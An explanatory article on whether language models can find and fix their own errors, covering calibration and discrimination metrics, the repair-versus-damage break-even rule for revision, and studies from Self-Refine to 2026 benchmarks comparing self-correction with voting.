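# Can AI systems find and correct their own blind spots?

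## What is a blind spot, and how is self-checking measured?

In artificial intelligence, a blind spot is an error or gap that a system does not notice by itself. Most current research on blind spots concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Saying that a model "notices" a fault means only that it corrects the answer, states low confidence, or writes that it does not know. Self-audit is any procedure in which a model examines its own answers, knowledge or behaviour for faults. It costs little because it needs no outside expert, but whatever misled the model the first time is usually still there when it checks.

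### How a language model answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For an answer of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, to a question $q$, it is

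$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3 \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid q, w_1, w_2),$$

and a longer answer adds one factor for each further token. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question asked fifteen times may bring fifteen different answers, or the same one every time. And nothing in the procedure goes back. Once a wrong token stands in the text the model carries on from it, and any correction has to come further along.

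The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build these models. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous collection of material, which produces a "base model". In post-training, developers shape how the model answers and behaves by training it on chosen examples and using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on either human preferences or a check such as whether a sum is correct.

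A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. This written working is called its "chain of thought". The same survey includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained how it fit every line, although sugar is white. A reasoning system compared a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The justification for the wrong answer was as fluent as the one for the correct answer, which is a large part of why self-checking is hard.

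### Known unknowns, missed errors and confident errors

If someone asks a chatbot what time their dentist appointment is on Thursday, the model can recognise that it has no access to their diary. This is a known unknown, and it does no harm as long as the model says it doesn't know. It becomes a blind spot only if the model makes up a time.

A different case is an error that a model would notice if something prompted it to look. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example in which the experimenter inserts the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 into a model's own reply, and the model ends its turn without comment. The model corrects the same error when it appears in the user's message, so it had the knowledge needed to correct its own reply.

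A model can also make a confident error, which is a wrong answer it gives repeatedly and with high stated confidence. Suppose a much-copied web page gives the wrong founding year for a town's museum, and a model has learned it. The model gives that year every time, at 95% confidence, and rechecking does not help because the model relies on the same wrong fact. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for the repetition. The researchers take the model's top-choice answer to a question, then draw fifteen more answers with some randomness. If all sixteen mean the same thing and the answer is wrong, it counts as a "self-consistent error". Researchers have to measure stated confidence separately.

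One wrong answer can't show whether a model lacked the knowledge to get it right or failed to use it. Distinguishing the two takes an experiment. In Tsui's comparison, if a model corrects an error in someone else's text but leaves the same error in its own, it had the knowledge. If it misses the error in both places, either explanation is still possible.

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, borrowed the term "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, to describe cases in which a predictive model is confident and wrong. Their example was a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Such pages make up less than 0.1% of the web, so even if the filter misses one in twenty of them, a person checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find a single miss. The usual shortcut is to check the pages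 on which the filter is least certain, which finds known unknowns but tends to pass over confident errors. The researchers therefore paid people to look for errors, with a bonus that grew with the filter's confidence in its mistake. Of the pages these people submitted, 27% exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages that the researchers sampled across the range of confidence scores. Among the errors people found for hate speech and adult content, a quarter were on pages that the model had been fully confident were harmless.

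*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a systematic way to search for confident errors. In its example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn only colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The confidence score doesn't reveal the error, so the search needs an "oracle", someone outside who knows the true label. Such errors cluster, since the classifier gets all the white dogs wrong together. The method therefore sorts the confident predictions into groups of similar cases and has the oracle check one from each group. The total number of checks is fixed, and the method uses most of the remaining ones on groups that have produced errors and some on groups it has barely tried.

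These classifiers returned only a label and a score. A language model can also follow instructions to reread its own work, so the middle case, an error the model would catch if prompted, is worth separating from the other two.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

Finding an error and correcting it are separate abilities, but a study that reports only the final score measures them together. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 model, with the first wrong step labelled if there was one. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right 52.9% of the time when asked to identify the step with the first mistake. When the researchers gave PaLM 2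 the true location and had it redo the solution from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When it restarted from a random step, it corrected 5% to 22%.

Two rates describe what a revision does. The repair rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If a model starts with accuracy $p$, it ends with

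$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

On a task about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues measured a repair rate ($r$) of 43.9% and a damage rate ($d$) of 6.7%, though the damage rate comes from only 45 answers. At those rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Review raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below $r/(r+d)$, here about 87%. The more accurate the first answers are, the lower the damage rate must be for review to help.

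Fixing an error is sometimes harder than finding it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fixed 16.9% of a set of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and only about 20% when told where the error was. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the abilities separately on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong solutions and fixed 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and fixed 29%. A model can evidently fix an error it never reported, perhaps by solving the problem again. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are no guide to current systems, but they show that finding and fixing errors need to be measured separately.

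The source of the information used in a correction also matters. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer with nothing new from tools, people or other models. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a search result or another model's review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this distinction because earlier studies had blurred it. Those studies let a model keep revising and used the answer key to stop it as soon as the answer was right. This prevented the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, but a user who had the answer key would not need the model. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of review and 74.7% after two. Later work on self-correction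 has had mixed results, and interpreting them requires first knowing what the model was told. Even "that is wrong", which GPT-4o-mini was told in the test above, is external feedback, because the model no longer has to detect the error itself.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that doesn't correct an error can still signal it by giving the answer low confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three sources of this confidence: token probabilities, a figure the model states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The three can disagree, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for another. Scoring either of the first two requires only two numbers per answer: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

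Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of success. Among all the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 70%, about 70% are right. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

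$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counted as half a win,

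$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to each answer. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. Every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

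Model B's stated confidence is 95% on its six right answers and 85% on its four wrong ones. With bins ten points wide, its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.37$. Bins twenty points wide would give 0.31, which shows how much ECE depends on the arbitrary choice of bin width. Its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.05^2 + 0.4 \times 0.85^2$, or about 0.29. Its AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one.

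Model A has the better ECE and Brier score, but Model B is more useful to someone who has time to check only four of the ten answers. Model A's confidence scores don't help the checker choose which answers to check, and four random picks will catch 1.6 errors on average. With Model B, the checker can pick the four answers with 85% confidence and catch all four errors.

### Rescaling

Model B's fault is that its numbers mean the wrong thing, and this can be mended from outside. One common repair, Platt scaling, which *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies to stated confidence, replaces each figure $c$ with

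$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, $\sigma$ is the function that undoes it, and $a$ and $b$ come from a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. For Model B, $a = 4.87$ and $b = -11.39$ leave 95% where it is and turn 85% into 5%.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B, as stated | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
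| Model B, rescaled | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 |

Rescaling cannot improve Model A's scores. All ten answers have a score of 60%, so any rule that changes 60% to another number gives them all the same new score, and 60% was already the best single choice. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the general point that rescaling cannot distinguish between answers that share a score.

The Brier score makes the asymmetry exact. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Group the answers by stated confidence $c_k$, write $\bar{y}_k$ for the accuracy in group $k$ and $\bar{y}$ for the accuracy overall, and

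$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

For Model A this is $0 - 0 + 0.24$, and for Model B it is $0.29 - 0.24 + 0.24$. Rescaling works on the first term, which is zero for Model A and equals Model B's whole score because the other two terms cancel. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls discrimination "the hard part" and calibration "the fixable part," and proves that no order-preserving rescaling of a single score can raise AUROC.

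Rescaling sometimes greatly reduces calibration error in real models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted several rescaling methods on half of a model's stated confidences and tested them on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, Platt scaling cut the ECE on a set of trivia questions from 0.568 to 0.008. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that has no $b$ and only stretches or squeezes the log-odds, got no lower than 0.302. This is probably because it can never move a confidence from above 50% to below it, and an overconfident model with an ECE of 0.568 must be wrong more than half the time. Temperature scaling could not fix Model B either. Even an ECE of 0.008 does not make the model good at spotting its own errors, because a rule that mapped every answer to the model's average accuracy would score just as well and would produce another Model A.

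So the case for Model B holds only if someone has first marked a sample of its answers, and if the gap between 85% and 95% means the same thing on new questions as it did on the marked ones.

AUROC can also mislead because it depends on which errors are in the test. Tan and colleagues tried a detector that treats widely varying answers as a sign of possible error. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the errors varied from one sample to the next, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent. An average over both kinds would have hidden the detector's failure on self-consistent errors, which are the hardest to detect.

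Pooling different tasks can also make a confidence ranking look poor even when the model ranks its answers well within each task. This can happen if the model states higher confidence throughout on a hard task than on an easy one. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports 239 comparisons in which one confidence score beat another within the tasks. Changing the mix of tasks reversed 66 of them, but rescaling the scores separately for each task prevented all of these reversals.

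Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each report had results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure.

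## When does a second look improve an answer?

In the usual form of a second look, software calls the same model three times. The first call contains the question and returns an answer. The second contains the question and that answer, with an instruction to look for mistakes, and returns a critique. The third contains all of this, with a request for a final answer. Some versions skip the critique and request a revised answer straight away. Others repeat the last two calls until the model finds no mistakes or a set number of rounds has passed. The model keeps nothing between calls except the text that the software passes along, so the only new material it receives is its own earlier writing. Models often miss errors in their own writing that they would correct in someone else's.

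Huang and colleagues give two examples of GPT-3.5 reviewing its own answers, one in which the review fixed a wrong answer and one in which it spoiled a right one. In the first problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't attend. She invites 16 people, and each bag costs $2. The model subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18, then found the error on review and gave the correct answer, $24. In the second problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but when prompted to find problems with its answer, it said it had made a mistake and gave a wrong answer instead.

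### The break-even rule

Whether revision pays depends on how often each of these happens. In terms of the repair rate $r$ and the damage rate $d$, accuracy after revision is $p' = p(1-d) + (1-p)\,r$, which exceeds the starting accuracy $p$ only when $(1-p)\,r > p\,d$, or

$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At 50% accuracy the repair rate only has to exceed the damage rate. At 75% it has to be more than three times as high, at 90% more than nine times, and at 99% more than 99 times.

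*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a model can be good at repairing its wrong answers and still become less accurate because it spoils too many right ones. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, started at 89.3% accuracy. It repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. The ratio of those rates is 6.4, but a model that starts at 89.3% needs a ratio of 8.4 to break even. Llama repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159, so its accuracy fell. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired only 20.7% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones. Its ratio was 14.5, well above the 6.1 it needed, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

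The wording of the second prompt affects how often models correct wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. Zhang gave eleven models five instructions on BoolQ, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the first answer to strong encouragement to change it, and held the first answers fixed. Average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least with a neutral request to double-check, and more forceful instructions to switch added more errors than corrections.

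If $r$ and $d$ stayed the same over many rounds of checking, accuracy would move toward the break-even level, $r/(r+d)$, whether it started above or below it. A model that started above that level would therefore keep losing accuracy with more checking.

### From Self-Refine to the first doubts

Hopes for self-correction date largely from March 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and rewrite their own work for up to four rounds. Each critique had to be specific and propose an action. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, criticized it as slow, and rewrote it using the formula N(N+1)/2. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points.

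Most of that gain came from tasks without a single right answer. In dialogue, GPT-4's 49-point gain is the gap between two shares of a head-to-head vote, not a rise in accuracy. Judges preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. On school mathematics, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than 5 points.

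In the same month, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the software adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent using these notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. On the programming test HumanEval, the method scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. But the method needs a signal that an attempt has failed. For programs, the signal came from tests that the model wrote and the computer ran. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, it came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

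Huang and colleagues removed the comparison with the answer key. When the key determined when to stop, GPT-3.5 had risen from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. Part of the gain with the key required no reasoning, because learning that an answer is wrong removes one option and permits another guess. The wrong options also tend to sound relevant, and an instruction to find problems may be enough to push a model onto one of them. GPT-4 lost less, falling from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0% on 200 school mathematics questions. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. The break-even formula would predict this large drop followed by a smaller one for a model that starts far above its long-run level. The researchers tried three wordings of the critique prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy.

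Huang and colleagues also found a simpler reason for one of Self-Refine's successes. The task was to write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision had raised coverage from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt had not clearly included the instruction to use them all. When Huang and colleagues added it, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in one attempt. Applying the Self-Refine procedure to those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

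Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024. They found no major study in which a model improved its best first answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. The apparent successes had used the answer key or started with poor prompts. For example, some of Self-Refine's prompts for first answers contained examples with wrong labels, while its prompts for revision contained good examples. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could usually revise well once they had reliable feedback, and that producing this feedback was the bottleneck. Outside tools and large-scale training could both provide reliable feedback.

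A second look can help on some tasks where an answer is easier to check than to produce. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, a model can check its list by asking separately where each person was born. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic.

### Where checking is easier than solving

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea behind these exceptions into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers to a question and rates each one, and the software discards those with low ratings. In this simple form the gap is

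$$\mathrm{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers kept} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}.$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, and its check passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, it keeps 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the kept answers (54/66) are right, 22 points above the original 60%. If the check passed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would not improve, however carefully the ratings were worded.

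A strong model has little room to improve, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the distance from perfect accuracy, which in this example gives 22/40, or 0.55. The break-even rule is limited for the same reason, because a model's repair rate isn't fixed. As accuracy rises, the remaining errors are probably harder to repair, while the ratio needed to break even also rises.

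The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers to each question. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap on mathematics grew steadily with the amount of pre-training computation. For nearly every checking method, the smallest models, with half a billion parameters, had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems. Most models also gained nothing on information retrieval, where a model that has learned a fact wrongly can only check its answer against that same wrong fact.

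Picking the best of 128 existing answers can't produce a new answer or turn a right answer into a wrong one, but rewriting an answer can do either. A positive gap, meaning that the selected answers are better on average than the full set, therefore shows that the model can tell better answers from worse ones to some extent. Whether it can use that ability to revise an answer well has to be tested separately.

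### Five models on six benchmarks

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues ran that test in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), using tasks they chose because a second look might help. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model receives a formula made of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible combinations, but checking one takes only a single pass through the clauses.

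BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) contains 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task, some multiple-choice and some with short written answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions, and the researchers used 200 of them in multiple-choice form. The other three tests were the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. The model answered and then revised its answer for SAT and the games, and for BBEH and HLE it wrote a critique before revising. No model had tools or an answer key.

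Each cell below gives accuracy, in per cent, before and after revision. The brackets show the share of all questions where revision corrected a wrong answer, then the share where it made a correct answer wrong.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, written answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (32.5 / 2.1) | 17.0 → 25.7 (12.7 / 4.1) | 27.75 → 26.5 (8.5 / 9.75) | 9.5 → 12.5 (9.0 / 6.0) |
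| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (17.9 / 0.0) | 28.75 → 31.9 (9.9 / 6.8) | 35.0 → 34.5 (12.75 / 13.25) | 11.0 → 13.5 (11.0 / 8.5) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (14.5 / 0.4) | 35.3 → 47.0 (14.1 / 2.4) | 39.0 → 42.75 (7.0 / 3.25) | 13.5 → 20.0 (15.0 / 8.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (22.6 / 0.4) | 38.2 → 43.4 (14.8 / 9.6) | 42.0 → 47.75 (15.5 / 9.75) | 16.5 → 23.5 (15.5 / 8.5) |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 (3.0 / 0.0) | 80.9 → 82.3 (1.8 / 0.4) | 84.0 → 85.1 (4.0 / 2.9) | 34.2 → 35.4 (10.6 / 9.3) |

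"Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT, BBEH and Codenames, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the rest, because Google withdrew the preview partway through. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 cells, a much better record than the 2023 one, though several of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The bracketed figures are shares of all questions, so they have to be converted before they go into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 of the 234 SAT formulas at the first attempt, or 75.64%. Revision repaired 42 of the other 57 and spoiled none, so $r$ is 42/57, or 73.7%, and $d$ is zero:

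$$p' = 0.7564 \times (1-0) + 0.2436 \times 0.737 = 0.936.$$

With a damage rate of zero, revision would have helped at any starting accuracy below 100%.

On multiple-choice BBEH the same model started with 140 right out of 400. It repaired 51 of its 260 wrong answers, so $r$ is 19.6%, and spoiled 53 of the 140 right ones, so $d$ is 37.9%:

$$p' = 0.35 \times (1-0.379) + 0.65 \times 0.196 = 0.345.$$

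A model that starts at 35% accuracy breaks even on revision when it repairs wrong answers at 0.54 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Here the ratio was 0.52, so accuracy fell by half a point. Revision still changed whether the answer was right on more than a quarter of the questions, and it made 53 correct answers wrong.

The HLE result warrants more scepticism because Claude Haiku 4.5's gain is weak evidence that it found its errors. The model first got 22 of the 200 questions right, then changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones, a damage rate of 77%. Its score still rose because it had 178 wrong answers to fix and fixed 22 of them. After revision it was right on 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong, so its first success made little difference to the second result. Something close to a fresh guess on every question would produce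 the same pattern, and can raise the score when the starting accuracy is only 11%.

Moves in the word games are better or worse rather than right or wrong, so revising one can't spoil a right answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved its Wordle score from 0.088 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means solving the puzzle on the first guess, and DeepSeek's Hangman score rose from 42.5 to 51.7. In Codenames, one player gives a single-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4% of its clues, and its score rose. Frequent revision can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and also improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have treated the invitation to reconsider as an instruction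 to change its clue, however good the first one was.

Stav and colleagues found that revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers are easier to verify. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 BBEH tasks for ease of verification, then compared the ratings with the average gain from revision. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. The correlation between gains and ratings of how much reasoning a task needs was 0.54. Movie recommendation, which scored low on both ratings, lost 4.3 points. Some tasks didn't fit the pattern. Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, gained the most (16.2 points) with a middling verifiability score, while matching brackets had the highest verifiability score and gained only 3.1 points. The correlation with verifiability is also partly due to averaging across models,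 which removes noise. For single models it ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it was significant for three of the five.

### Would the same computation do more elsewhere?

The main objection to these gains is that a second pass uses extra computation, which helps even when the model isn't asked to criticise anything. The standard alternative is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times with some randomness and the software returns the most common answer. Kamoi and colleagues say that studies must compare self-correction with methods that use similar amounts of computation before claiming that it beats them. Stav and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they list its absence among their study's limitations.

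Huang and colleagues tested a debate method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and revise one another's answers. After two rounds and nine responses, the method scored 83.0% on school mathematics, up from 76.7% for a single answer. A plain vote over nine independent answers scored higher, at 88.2%.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, applied the test to Self-Refine and Reflexion. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) each answered 150 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 150 from MATH-500 (competition problems). Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including critiques, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a vote that used the same number of tokens.

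| Model size and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six rows, three rounds of critique and revision gave exactly the same accuracy as a single answer while using roughly five or six times the compute. Mirzaei compared seven methods, and none was reliably better than voting. In ten of the 36 comparisons, the method was reliably worse.

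One of those comparisons isolates the act of judging. Mirzaei had each model write eight answers and choose the best, and compared that choice with a vote, which takes the most common answer among the same eight. Voting scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models. The 1.5B model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time, so it was hardly comparing them. At 7B the difference shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and a larger model might well judge better than a vote.

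Some evidence favours revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that refining an answer repeatedly beat sampling answers in parallel with the same amount of computation, for larger open models including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. The method took a weighted vote over the successive answers instead of simply using the last one. *PAG* (2025) started from the same 1.5B Qwen2.5 model but trained it to correct itself. After that training, a vote over eight answers, each revised once, beat a vote over unrevised answers that used four times the computation on MATH-500. Mirzaei's result therefore applies to small models prompted to criticise themselves, and doesn't rule out gains from training or scale.

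The objection to the June 2026 result is serious for multiple-choice questions, where the gains are small and voting is easy. On SAT, a vote may not find the correct answers, because two correct solutions to a formula can assign different values to the variables. The natural comparison there is a second independent attempt, with some way of telling which attempt is right. Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 75.6% of the formulas on its first attempt. With a second attempt, it would reach 94.1% if it solved the same share of the formulas it had failed and always recognised the right solution. Assuming the same success rate is generous, since those formulas are probably harder. Revision reached 93.6%. This doesn't prove that revising an answer works better than starting again, but the check was reliable, since none of the 177 initially correct answers was lost.

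Mistral Large's results are stronger evidence that revision itself helps. It solved 34.6% of the formulas at first, then repaired 49.7% of its failures, a higher rate than on its first attempts. However, the first prompt was only to find values that satisfy every clause, while the second included a procedure for checking the clauses one by one. Putting that procedure in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain without revision, as with the list of concepts in Self-Refine.

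### Answers that the grader could not read

Some gains from a second look don't come from better reasoning. For example, a model may reach the length limit before it writes its final answer, so the grading program marks the reply wrong. If the model then writes the same solution more briefly and ends with the answer, the program counts this as a correction.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how common this is by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

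$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

The content part of the change in score comes from questions where the grader could read both the first answer and the revision. The recovered part comes from questions where it could read only the revision, and the lost part from questions where it could read only the first answer. These two format parts together outweighed the content part on the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common. Revision appeared to do harm with one set of prompts and to help the same models on the same tasks with a repaired set, but the content part stayed small with both. On two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, the content part was exactly zero in all five tests, although the total gain was as high as 27.5 points.

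To check the explanation, the researchers took the reasoning a model had already written and forced the model to state an answer in a readable form. Across 14 combinations, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total effect and the content part. Some of the remaining difference may be real correction.

The largest gains that Zhang reports may be a poor guide to what revision adds to a good first answer. Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. But Zhang records a first-answer accuracy of 21.7% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, while Mirzaei measured 88.7% for a model of the same name and size on a sample of the same questions. The set-up probably explains the difference, since some of Zhang's prompts ask directly for a final answer and some runs had tight length limits.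 When first-answer accuracy is as low as 17% or 22%, the second pass may be giving the model its first proper chance to work the problem out.

### Small models

Small models make many mistakes, so by the break-even rule they should have the most to gain from a second look. Several results from 2026 suggest that they often can't benefit from one. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), Igitkhanian and Arakelyan gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters an unusually easy version of the task. The models first answered mathematics and logic questions. For each wrong answer, the researchers showed the model its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that did not give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with its hint.

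Only wrong answers got a second try, so the process couldn't turn a right answer wrong. Even so, accuracy rose by an average of just 4.4 points, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many of these hints repeated themselves, drifted into unrelated statements or continued the text of the problem. A model that can't explain its mistake when shown the right answer is unlikely to find the mistake without it. The researchers removed answers that leaked into the hints, but such filters are imperfect, and any missed leaks would have made the hints look more useful than they were.

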